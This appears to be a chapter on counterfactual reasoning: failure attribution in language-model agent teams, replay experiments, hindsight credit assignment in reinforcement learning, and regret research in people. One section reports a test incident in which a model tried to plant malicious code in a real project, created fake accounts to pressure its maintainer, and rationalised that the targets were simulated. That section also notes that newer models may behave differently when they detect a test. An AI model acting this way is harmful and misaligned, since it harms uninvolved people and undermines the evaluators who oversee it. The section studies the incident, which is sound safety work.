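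Both measures apply unchanged to artificial agents. Suppose three agents review a program, two approvals are enough to release it, and all three approve a version with a serious bug. Each approval has a responsibility of 1/2. If the bug was in a file that only one agent had opened, that agent would have more blame than the others. Logs help in assessing blame because they usually record what information an agent received, though not what it concluded from it.

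### Finding the faulty step in a team of agents

Language models often work in teams where, for example, one plans, another searches the web and a third writes code. When a team fails, its developers want to know which agent went wrong and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this question, called Who&When. It counts an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the correct answer is the earliest one.

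This is a but-for test with a tie-break, so it has the same problem with overdetermination. In the team with three reviewers, correcting any one approval would still leave two, so none of the approvals is a decisive error and all the responsibility falls on the agent that wrote the bug. Zhang and colleagues also specify that, after a correction, later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in a run decisive even if it was harmless, because correcting it removes all the later mistakes. If later agents instead respond as they ordinarily would, a run with two separate fatal errors may have no decisive error.

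Who&When contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web research and other tools. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled and 58 from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs and labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The labels are expert opinions about a counterfactual, because nobody reran the systems to check them.

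Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to do the same job by reading the whole log at once, by judging it one step at a time, or by repeatedly splitting it and choosing the half they thought contained the error. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and on the hand-designed team no method found more than 8.77% of the decisive steps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a method based on causal inference, published later in 2025, reached 36.2% for naming the step.

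In 2026, Jiale Liu and colleagues built a much larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, from 12,326 failed runs. As *ReCast* (2026) describes, they started with successful runs, injected one error into each, and kept those that then failed. This gives each label a causal basis that an expert's reading can't provide. But if a system samples its later steps again after the injection, some runs will fail by chance. If a system fails on 20% of reruns from a certain point even without an injected error, one in five harmless injections there would be followed by a failure, and the benchmark would label the injection as the cause.

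Artificial errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found giveaway cues in Who&When Pro. It also found that a simple classifier reading one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes injected and natural errors. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on the injected errors and worse on the natural ones, so which of them scores higher overall depends on the mix.

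For this reason, no single score represents the state of the art in 2026. *DeFA* (2026) tests its method on the original benchmark and 300 text runs selected from Who&When Pro, some of which have several acceptable answers. *BLADE* (2026) tests on a different selection and first removes the data that reveal where the errors were injected. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions whether there should be one right answer, and provides 289 runs that experts labelled from several perspectives. Allowing more than one answer seems sensible, because the but-for test can fail to identify any cause when an outcome is overdetermined.

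A developer who can run the system again doesn't have to rely on a judge's reading of the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, review several methods that do this:

- DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved step and resumes the run.
- CausalFlow replaces a step and executes what follows where it can, and otherwise predicts it.
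- REFLECT inserts a message that repairs a suspected error. It also tries irrelevant messages and repairs at the wrong step, in case any interruption would have helped.
- Causal Agent Replay keeps the recorded actions up to a step, changes that step, and runs the rest repeatedly to get a range of outcomes.

Such tests are still rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 papers on why agents fail. One coder found one paper that restored a run partway through and continued it with the same agent, and the other found three.

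### Dividing one action's effect among several agents

Finding a decisive action doesn't explain how it led to the outcome. In a team, one agent's action affects the outcome by changing both the situation and what the other agents do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two effects.

Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of a simulated patient with sepsis, treated by a clinician and an AI assistant. The treatment failed, but in the same episode it would have had an 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. To divide up this effect, the researchers imagine a case in which the clinician doesn't override the AI, but both later act as they would have after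 the override.

| Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | As they happened | 0 |
| As it happened | As they would have been after the override | 0.374 |
| Override | As they would have been after the override | 0.82 |

The change in later decisions accounts for 0.374, or 45.6% of the total. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, comes from the override's effect on the patient's condition.

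They divide the first part between the clinician and the AI using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. Suppose changing only the clinician's later decisions would add 0.10, and changing only the AI's would add 0.20. The clinician adds 0.10 when joining first and 0.174 when joining second, so the clinician's share is the average, 0.137. The AI's share is 0.237. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, these shares add up to the whole.

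The main division of the effect depends partly on a convention about which change to consider first. Suppose a patient recovers only if an override improves their condition and the doctors also change their later decisions. This method starts by changing only the later decisions, which achieves nothing, so it credits the entire effect to the patient's condition. It would credit the entire effect to the doctors if it started with the patient's condition, because changing that alone also achieves nothing. The numbers also depend on what Triantafyllou and colleagues call noise monotonicity, an assumption about the coupling that we can't test using forward probabilities.

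### What a replay shows

Suppose a team of agents failed a task after one of them misread a date. The developers restore the run to that point and continue it 100 times with the mistake and 100 times with the correct date. The team fails 60 times with the mistake and 20 times without it. Correcting the date at that point therefore lowers the failure rate by 40 percentage points.

This is the average effect of an intervention, and it doesn't determine whether the correction would have saved the run that failed. Tian and Pearl's bounds put the probability that it would have between (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6 = 2/3 and 1. To narrow that range, the developers have to hold the run's randomness fixed, as the boat had to hold its current fixed.

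For software this is possible in principle. A program's random numbers usually come from a generator that produces a fixed sequence from a starting number called a seed. Anyone who saves the seed and the position in the sequence has the hidden factors and doesn't need to infer them.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how easily restoring a saved state can go wrong. They used a test environment where tools fail at random and a fixed program, rather than a language model, chooses the actions. They saved 24 states and restored each one several times, using the live run's seed. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots hadn't recorded how far the live run had got through its random sequence. When the snapshots included this position, every copy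 matched the live run. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the error, and so would comparing final scores, which were the same in every case.

Even a faithful copy doesn't guarantee a sound counterfactual. If the corrected run makes one extra tool call, that call uses up a random number, and every later event gets a number meant for something else. Giving each kind of event its own sequence of random numbers reduces this problem. When a company hosts a model on its own servers, outsiders often can't control the randomness at all, so they can estimate only average effects.

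The developers also have to decide what else to restore. If the agent mistakenly deleted a file, and the developers remove the mistake from its history without restoring the file, they test only the effect of what the agent remembers. Coding agents in ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task began with a correctly repaired program, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of their own earlier work. The files differed between these two conditions, so a test that edited only the agent's memory could give a very different result.

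### What a language model would have done in another situation

A language model's actions are partly random because it draws each token, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution. Researchers have used the Gumbel-max model to infer what a language model would have written in another situation. They keep the random numbers that produced the observed tokens and change the prompt.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) objects that the token-level method preserves the agent's choice of token rather than the meaning of its action. In the paper's example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The method is then used to infer what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, where option 2 is to face the animal and the other two options are cautious. Because the agent chose "2" with the bear,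 the method makes "2" more likely with the lion, so it treats hiding from a bear as evidence that the agent would have confronted a lion.

Their alternative works with the meaning of the action:

1. Classify the observed action, here as cautious, and infer the hidden factor behind that classification.
2. Use this factor to predict how likely the agent is to be cautious in the new situation.
3. Choose among the cautious options, and among the bold ones, in proportion to their ordinary probabilities.

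Suppose the agent's ordinary probabilities with the lion are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for options 1, 2 and 3, which makes caution 50% likely. If its behaviour with the bear raises this to 80%, the probabilities become 0.48, 0.20 and 0.32.

In tests on text games, short biographies and Reddit comments, Pona and colleagues found that their method kept the meaning of actions more consistent than the token-level method did. But they designed it to preserve consistency, so this doesn't show that its answers are true. The answers also depend on how we classify actions. If we classify them by whether the agent stays put, then hiding from the bear makes facing the lion more likely.

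The two methods suit different questions. An engineer who has the program's random numbers can find out exactly which token they would have produced after another prompt, and the answer is a fact about the program even if it looks odd. The abstract method is better for simulating a person or judging whether the model tends to be cautious, because the token produced by one particular set of random numbers matters little for those purposes.

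### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model instead tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of the 43 test runs.

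During the attack, the model stated that the people it was targeting were simulated. This false belief may have caused the attack. To test this explanation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the moment before the model submitted the code. They replaced the transcript with a summary of the kind that agents use on long tasks, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another system simulated its tools' responses. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

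With about four additions, most of the model's answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These replays used fresh randomness and an approximate copy of the original state, so they estimate average effects. Here, the averages are nearly enough to answer the hindsight question too. If an attack occurs in every run, with or without the extra information, then the information made no difference in any run, however the runs are paired. The explicit instruction reduced the attack rate from 100% to 12%. Since an attack occurred in every run without it, Tian and Pearl's upper and lower bounds coincide, and the instruction would have prevented a given attack with probability 0.88. This figure is rough because it comes from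 only 25 runs.

The conclusion that the false belief made no difference has two limits. The replays began after the model had settled on its plan, and the belief may have mattered when it was choosing one. Preemption is also possible. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, such as the presence of a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. If the model could replace any refuted argument with another, then the argument it used could have caused the attack and still failed the but-for test, as Suzy's throw does.

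Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the pattern as motivated reasoning, probably aimed at completing the task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave more such arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Its answers to direct questions show that it could draw the right conclusion from the information in the edited summaries, so ignorance would be a poor excuse for attacking in those runs.

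To see how general the behaviour was, they also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. Newer Anthropic models did so in at most 1% of runs, but these models also recognized much more often that they were being tested on whether they behave as intended. Their lower rates could therefore reflect better training or better detection of tests, and comparing attack rates can't separate the two.

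## Learning from hindsight by separating skill from luck

An agent that learns by trial and error faces the credit assignment problem: working out which earlier actions contributed to a later reward. Often the agent receives only a single number after each attempt. A chess program, for example, may make forty moves and then learn only that it won. Some of those moves were good, some were bad, and perhaps the opponent blundered.

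### The basic rule and its noise

Many learning agents use a policy gradient, a rule that makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. The simplest version is Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm (1992). If π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, and G is the total reward after the action, the policy's parameters change by an amount proportional to

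G × ∇ log π(a)

where ∇ log π(a) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely. A bad action also gets a boost if a reward happens to follow it, but over many attempts the better actions get larger boosts.

Suppose the boat tosses a coin to choose between push 3 and push 5, and its reward is the distance it travels in kilometres. Apart from a constant factor, the update in favour of push 5 is the distance if the boat pushed 5, and the negative of the distance if it pushed 3. The table shows this update for all six equally likely trips, along with two versions that subtract something from the distance first.

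| Push | Current | Distance | Plain rule | Subtracting 4 km | Subtracting what push 4 would have covered in the same current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2 | 3 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | +5 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | +2 | 7 | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | +2 | 5 | −5 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | | | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Variance | | | 56/3 | 8/3 | 0 |

All three versions favour push 5 by the same amount on average, but they differ in their variance, the average squared deviation from that mean. The plain rule rewards the boat for any distance it covers. When the average distance, 4 km, is subtracted, only better-than-average trips count in an action's favour. The remaining variance of 8/3 equals the variance of the current, (4 + 0 + 4)/3. Subtracting the distance a fixed reference push would have covered in the same current removes this variance too.

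The amount subtracted is called a baseline. To estimate the average update with a standard error of 0.1, the boat needs about 1,867 trips with the plain rule, 267 with the constant baseline and one with the hindsight baseline. But the hindsight baseline requires abduction, because the boat has to infer the current first.

### When a baseline is safe

A baseline b changes the average update by b times the average of ∇ log π(a). If b is the same whichever action the agent takes, this change is zero, because

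Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm, and the last holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline may depend on the current because the current is independent of which way the coin fell, so the argument applies separately to the trips in each current.

The result fails if information about the action leaks into the baseline. In the extreme case, the baseline counts the boat's whole distance as luck, so subtracting it leaves an update of zero on every trip. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) calls this "learned helplessness", because the agent learns as if its actions had no effect.

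A leak can also teach the agent the wrong preference. Suppose the boat wrongly estimates that push 5 moves it only 2 km in still water. After each trip with push 5, it overestimates the current's contribution by 3 km, so its baseline is 3 km too high and the update is −2. Trips with push 3 still give an update of +1. The average update is −0.5, so the boat learns to prefer the weaker push.

### Holding luck fixed

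In a team, each agent's luck includes what its teammates do. If five robots share one reward, a robot that does something useless will still get credit when the other four do well. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer (2002) proposed difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action instead. Calculating that difference usually requires a simulator, and the choice of default action is often unclear.

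Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both problems with a method called COMA. During training, a central network called a critic learns Q(s, u), the total reward to expect when the team is in situation s and takes the joint action u. The credit for one agent's action is

Q(s, u) − Σ π(a′) Q(s, u with a′ in place of the agent's action)

The sum is the expected reward if the agent had sampled its action from its own policy while its teammates did what they actually did. It doesn't depend on the action the agent took, so the average update stays correct. In combat scenarios in the video game StarCraft, COMA did better on average than other methods that trained a policy and a critic together. Its best agents were competitive with central controllers that could see the whole battlefield.

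COMA holds the teammates' actions fixed but averages over all other luck, because its critic predicts expected rewards without considering how the episode ended. Mesnard and colleagues use what happened later. In their example, Alice plays football with strangers and makes mistakes, but her team wins because her partner, Megan, is excellent. The plain rule reinforces Alice's mistakes, and so does a baseline that gives her team an even chance of winning, which was a reasonable estimate before the game. By the end, Alice has seen how good Megan is and can tell that her team was likely to win anyway, so she should learn very little from the victory.

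Their method, counterfactual credit assignment (CCA), learns which features of the later part of the episode to use. One network extracts features that help predict the reward. Another predicts the agent's action from those features, and training penalizes the first network whenever these predictions are better than the policy's probabilities, so what remains in the features should be information about luck. Mesnard and colleagues prove that if the features are independent of the action, the average update is correct and the difference between reward and baseline varies no more than it would with an ordinary baseline.

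In practice, the hindsight information that counterfactual credit assignment (CCA) uses is not fully independent of the agent's action. In a task where the agent had to match a number and received a noisy reward, the noise hardly affected CCA but badly slowed the plain policy gradient method. With almost no noise, CCA did worse than the plain method, because the hindsight information still contained some information about the action and the agent attributed part of its own success to luck.

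### Reasoning back from the outcome

Another family of methods starts from the outcome and works out which action probably led to it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) divides the probability that the agent chose an action, given what happened later, by the action's ordinary probability, and weights the later reward by this ratio.

If the boat travelled 7 km, it must have pushed 5, so the ratio for push 5 is 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2. If it travelled 1 km, the ratio is 0. Distances of 3 and 5 km are equally likely with either push, so the ratio is 1. Averaging the weighted distances over all trips gives (1/6 × 2 × 7) + (1/3 × 5) + (1/3 × 3) = 5 km, which is the correct value for push 5. The calculation also uses trips on which the boat pushed 3 to estimate the value of push 5.

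Despite its name, this method doesn't answer a hindsight counterfactual. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is how much more likely an outcome is with the action than with the policy's usual mix of actions, so it depends only on forward probabilities. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe a related measure, based on the total reward, as an action's impact when the environment's randomness is unchanged. The boat example contradicts this description. After a trip of 5 km the measure is 0, as if the push had made no difference, but in the same current the other push would have taken the boat either 3 or 7 km.

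In *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), Meulemans, Schug and colleagues identified a practical weakness in the version that conditions on later states. Detailed states often reveal what the agent did. If the boat's final state includes its fuel gauge, the gauge shows which push the boat used, so the method gives all the credit to that push and reduces to REINFORCE. Their alternative, COCOA, conditions on the reward or on the object that produced it to estimate whether the agent would still have got the reward with a different action. It uses the same kind of ratio minus 1, so it too measures an average tendency and doesn't infer the luck of the particular episode.

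In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) found that COCOA also has a weakness, because it applies the plain rule to immediate rewards. The boat's only reward comes straight after its only action, so COCOA has the full variance of 56/3. Ramesh and colleagues propose weighting the immediate reward as well, which reduces the variance to 22/3. In their test, an agent's first choice affected only a small reward 50 steps later, with larger random rewards in between. COCOA learned much more slowly than the new method, even though both had exact hindsight probabilities.

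Hindsight experience replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, relabels a failure as a success at a different goal. If the boat was aiming for 5 km and stopped at 3 km, the method stores the trip as an example of how to travel 3 km. This lets the agent learn even when it rarely reaches its real goal, but the method doesn't estimate what another push would have done. It can also credit the agent's actions for a lucky outcome. If the boat travels 5 km with push 3 and a favourable current, the method stores that trip as an example of how to travel 5 km.

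### Comparing a real episode with its imagined alternatives

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, ask the hindsight question directly. Their algorithm, REINFORCE Look Back (RLB), has four steps:

1. Act in the real environment and record the episode.
2. Go back to a state in that episode, draw new actions from the policy, and predict what they would have led to if the environment's randomness had been the same. Repeat this until there is a group of m episodes, one real and the rest imagined.
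3. Compare the total reward of each episode with the average of the others in its group.
4. Update the policy using the whole group.

An existing method, RLOO, makes the same comparison but gives each episode its own randomness. For the boat with groups of two trips, the variance of the update is 11/3 with RLOO and 1 with RLB. The difference, 8/3, again comes from the current. RLB still has some variance because half of its groups use the same push twice and so produce no update.

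The coupling matters less here than in judging a single trip. Kim and colleagues prove that RLB's average update is correct for any structural causal model that makes the right forward predictions, even if it matches the outcomes of different actions wrongly. Suppose the boat wrongly believes that push 5 takes it through the channel where the current reverses. On two trips out of three, it will be wrong about what the other push would have done, but the errors cancel and its average update is still exactly 1. However, the variance rises to 19/3, so RLOO would have worked better. An agent can therefore learn correctly from counterfactuals that no data could confirm. By contrast, the boat that underrated its motor learned the wrong lesson because its forward predictions were wrong, and ordinary experience could have corrected those.

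Kim and colleagues tested this in RiverSwim, a small benchmark where an agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward. They tried four couplings, and the average update pointed in almost exactly the right direction with each one. The variance was about the same as RLOO's for a policy that acted at random, and roughly half of RLOO's for a policy that was close to optimal.

Whether RLB reduces variance depends on what the randomness does. Luck that raises or lowers the results of all actions together cancels within a group. Randomness that decides which action is better does not, and sharing it makes matters worse, because the whole group then learns from a single draw. If σ_luck and σ_inter are the standard deviations of these two kinds of randomness, RLB is sure to have the lower variance when

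σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) σ_inter

For groups of four, a cautious bound requires luck to be about 3.8 times as large as the interaction. In a simple test built to find the real threshold, RLB matched RLOO when luck was 1.58 times as large. With no common luck, RLB had 3.45 times the variance of RLOO and learned slightly less well. At the end of training, it chose the better action with probability 0.835, compared with 0.855 for RLOO.

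### What the experiments found

The clearest results come from a version of the number-matching task where random noise shifts the agent's choice before it is scored. The table gives the variance of the update at three noise levels. Each method used the same number of episodes.

| Method | Noise 0.1 | Noise 30 | Noise 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with an ordinary baseline | 95.4 | 20,995 | 301,304 |
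| RLOO | 70.6 | 18,794 | 268,276 |
| CCA | 36.8 | 8,465 | 121,238 |
| RLB | 70.6 | 1,551 | 5,989 |

CCA's low variance at the lowest noise level is misleading, because its average update differs from the correct update by about half the correct update's size. At the highest noise level, RLB's variance is 1/45 of RLOO's. After 10 million attempts at that level, RLB's average reward was −25.5 and RLOO's was −56.9, and the best possible reward is 0.

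These figures use exact counterfactuals from the simulator, which a real agent wouldn't have. Kim and colleagues also trained a small network on pairs of outcomes that shared the same noise, and RLB did as well with this learned model as with the exact one. An ordinary world model of the same size was much less accurate. It has to learn the distribution of the noise, whereas a counterfactual model can infer the noise from the observed outcome and needs to learn only what the action changes.

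Such pairs are available only in a simulator. Kim and colleagues therefore used a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, for Chrome's dinosaur game, where a running dinosaur must jump, duck or stand to avoid obstacles. They trained the model on ordinary recordings, ran it backwards to find the noise that reproduced the next frame, and reused that noise with a different action. *Counterfactual World Models* proved that training on ordinary experience can't guarantee correct answers from this procedure. However, RLB requires only a coupling that fits the forward probabilities, not correct answers about individual frames.

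The procedure could still leak the agent's action into the baseline. A classifier given the recovered noise identified the agent's action 98% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But a classifier given the imagined frames did no better than one given only the scene beforehand and the new action, so the leak apparently didn't reach the part that affects learning.

| Method | Obstacles hit | Standard deviation across 15 training runs |
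|---|---|---|
| RLOO, simulator | 7.31% | 14.21 |
| RLOO, learned world model | 7.89% | 14.10 |
| RLB, simulator | 3.29% | 0.36 |
| RLB, learned counterfactual model | 3.77% | 1.15 |
| PPO | 3.27% | 0.86 |

RLOO's large spread suggests that a few of its runs went badly wrong and that much of RLB's advantage over it is reliability. The last row is the most important for judging whether hindsight is necessary, because it shows that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that uses no counterfactual reasoning, matched RLB's collision rate. The learned counterfactual model was also slow to run. A hundred policy updates took 75 minutes with it and less than 8 with the simulator.

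In two more tasks, rewards came some time after the actions that earned them. In one, the agent had to pick up a key, pass a series of random rewards, and then open a door. After about 2 million steps, RLB with a learned model succeeded 98.2% of the time and PPO 98.1%. In the other, the agent switched between several problems and saw the result of each choice only later. RLB reached 99.99% on this task, better than every other method tested, including PPO. RLOO with a learned world model reached 93.6%, and plain RLOO 82.0%. The versions with learned models made about four times as many policy updates as the simulator-based versions from the same amount of experience, which probably explains part of their lead.

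### Credit for single steps of a language-model agent

The problem is acute for language-model agents, because a session can contain thousands of words and dozens of tool calls but end in one verdict. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization*, point out that GRPO and DAPO, two algorithms for training models to reason, give every token the same credit, so "Let me think" gets as much as the calculation that produces the answer. Their method hides one stretch of reasoning at a time, measures how much less probable the answer becomes, and gives more weight to the stretches whose absence lowers that probability most.

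Other methods apply the same idea to larger units. *TRACER* (2026) trains an agent to decide how much of each tool's context to keep. A learned model predicts how much trouble the agent's decisions will cause later, then predicts it again with one tool's context kept in full. The difference indicates which omission was likely to cause trouble, even though the whole session yields only one reward. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* estimates how much a step contributes to final success by, for example, deleting it, rather than rewarding steps merely because they look like searching or checking.

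*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) deals with pairs of models in which a Thinker's output helps a Solver answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the Solver gets alone. The Solver's solo attempt is a safe baseline because it doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, but it is also a separate attempt with its own luck. If the pair succeeds 80% of the time and the Solver alone 60%, the Thinker's average credit is correctly 0.2. On any one question, though, the credit is 1 with probability 0.32, −1 with probability 0.12 and otherwise 0, so it is weak evidence of whether the Thinker helped on that question.

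The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) criticizes methods that show a model the outcome and ask it to judge the earlier steps, because "knowing the outcome does not by itself distinguish luck from causal contribution". It also criticizes methods that replace a step with a default, because the credit then depends on which default the designer chose and which model continues from there. The survey recommends calling such scores estimates relative to a model unless someone has checked them by restoring the session and running the alternative. Failure attribution needs the same test, which is just as demanding here.

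### Do capable agents need it?

The derivation of the baseline already rules out the strongest form of the claim. Subtracting luck doesn't change the average update, so an agent that never does it still gets the same updates on average, but with more noise, which averages out with enough experience.

In a version of the key-and-door task where random rewards obscured the learning signal, Mesnard and colleagues found that an ordinary actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and a critic but uses no hindsight, needed about 3 billion steps to learn to open the door 80% of the time. CCA needed far fewer. When they made the other rewards predictable, the ordinary agent solved the task perfectly, and hindsight gave CCA no advantage. Ramesh and colleagues likewise recommend standard actor-critic methods when informative feedback closely follows the action.

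Averaging N independent updates divides their variance by N, so the 45-fold reduction in the number-matching task has about the same effect as collecting 45 times as much experience. An agent training in a fast simulator can collect that much, but a robot that wears out or an agent whose every attempt takes a day can't. Even in simulation, either reducing variance or collecting more experience can work better. In a test with many agents sharing one reward, exact counterfactuals for 60 agents required 181 runs of the environment per update, and CCA learned more from the same number of runs. RLB overtook CCA only when learned models replaced the extra runs.

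Better forward prediction could also make hindsight unnecessary. Mesnard and colleagues note that an agent that knows the average result of every action can calculate the ideal update with no variance. If the agent knows that a boat's two pushes average 3 and 5 km, it can learn nothing more about them from the current on any particular trip. Hindsight helps while the agent is still estimating those averages, and most when its surroundings are much harder to predict than the effects of its actions.

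## Regret and counterfactual thought in people and animals

If hindsight helps most when experience is scarce and events are hard to predict, it should be useful to people and animals. People think "if only" without prompting, and psychologists have studied which alternatives they imagine, whether they learn from them and how hindsight misleads them.

### Which alternatives come to mind

In "The Simulation Heuristic" (1982), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge how close an alternative was by how easily they can imagine it. They described two travellers who share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive thirty minutes after their separate flights were due to leave. Mr Crane learns that his flight left on time, while Mr Tees learns that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Asked who would be more upset, 96% of respondents chose Mr Tees.

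Both men expected to miss their flights, and both did, but it is easier to imagine saving five minutes in traffic than thirty. They should learn the same thing despite the difference in how they feel, because each would have had to leave thirty minutes earlier to catch a flight that departed on time.

In another of their stories, a man dies in a collision after taking an unusual route home. Readers who completed a sentence beginning "if only" tended to change the route. When the story had him take his usual route at an unusual time, they tended to change the time. Nothing in the story suggests that either choice made a collision more likely, so the alternative that comes to mind first may not help prevent the next accident.

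### Learning from "if only"

According to the functional theory, thoughts about how things could have gone better prepare people to do better next time. Psychologists call these thoughts upward counterfactuals, and thoughts about how things could have gone worse downward counterfactuals. Neal Roese tested the theory in three experiments in "The Functional Basis of Counterfactual Thinking" (1994). In the first, people felt better after downward thoughts than after upward ones. In the second, upward thoughts strengthened students' intentions to do things that would help them succeed. In the third, people solved anagrams, thought about their performance and then tried more anagrams. They improved most after upward thoughts that added an action, such as "if only I had tried another method", rather than removed one.

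These results support the theory, but a thought of this kind already contains a plan for next time. Someone who had planned to try another method, without thinking about the past, might have improved just as much.

Later work found that upward thoughts can also hold people back. Sean McCrea (2008) found that a thought like "I would have done better if I had practised" can serve as an excuse that protects self-esteem and reduces the motivation to prepare. John Petrocelli and Anna Harris (2011) studied the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens a different door with no prize behind it, and the player can stick with the first choice or switch. Switching wins 2/3 of the time. Players who switched and lost were more likely to think "if only" than players who stuck and lost, and players who had more of these thoughts were slower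 to learn to switch.

These thoughts were true, because a player who loses by switching would always have won by sticking. A player who loses by sticking would likewise have won by switching, and sticking loses twice as often, so someone who gave every loss equal weight would learn to switch. The players went wrong because they imagined the alternative more readily after losing by switching.

### Regret as a learning signal

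People feel disappointment when a result is worse than they expected, and regret when they realize that a different choice would have turned out better. Camille, Coricelli and colleagues (2004), in *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, separated the two emotions with a gambling game. Each player chose between two wheels of fortune. Each wheel had two possible results, each a win or loss of 50 or 200 units, and the sizes of its sectors showed the odds. In some rounds only the chosen wheel spun, and in others both did, so the player also saw what the other wheel would have paid.

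The 18 healthy players were unhappy about losing 50 if the other wheel had won 200, but roughly indifferent if it had lost 200. Even winning 50 felt bad if the other wheel had won 200. Five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the brain just above the eyes, preferred winning to losing, but the other wheel's result made no difference to how they felt. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes responded like the healthy players.

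The healthy players gained 367 units on average, mostly in rounds where they saw both results. The patients lost 110 on average and did no better when they saw both. Camille and colleagues conclude that regret helps people learn to choose well. But the damage may have stopped the patients from using information about the wheel they didn't choose, which would have prevented both the regret and the learning. The researchers also arranged the game so that the wheel with the higher expected value won less often than the other, which penalized the patients for the sensible strategy of choosing by expected value.

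Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues (2005), in *Regret and its avoidance*, scanned the brains of 15 healthy volunteers over 192 rounds of a similar game. When volunteers had made the choice themselves and saw the results of both wheels, the medial orbitofrontal cortex was more active the more the other wheel had outperformed theirs. They made more regret-avoiding choices as the session went on. Just before they chose, activity in this region and in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, increased with the amount of regret they had accumulated.

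The evidence that players were avoiding regret depends on how the two papers measured it. If x is the higher result on a wheel and y the lower, their measure of how far regret favours wheel 1 is

r = |y₂ − x₁| − |y₁ − x₂|

This compares the worst result on each wheel with the best on the other. Unless every result on one wheel is worse than every result on the other, it simplifies to (x₁ + y₁) − (x₂ + y₂), the difference between the wheels' totals, regardless of the odds. Players who paid too little attention to the odds would therefore also seem to be avoiding regret. Testing whether r also predicts choices when the other wheel's result stays hidden could check this, but neither paper did so.

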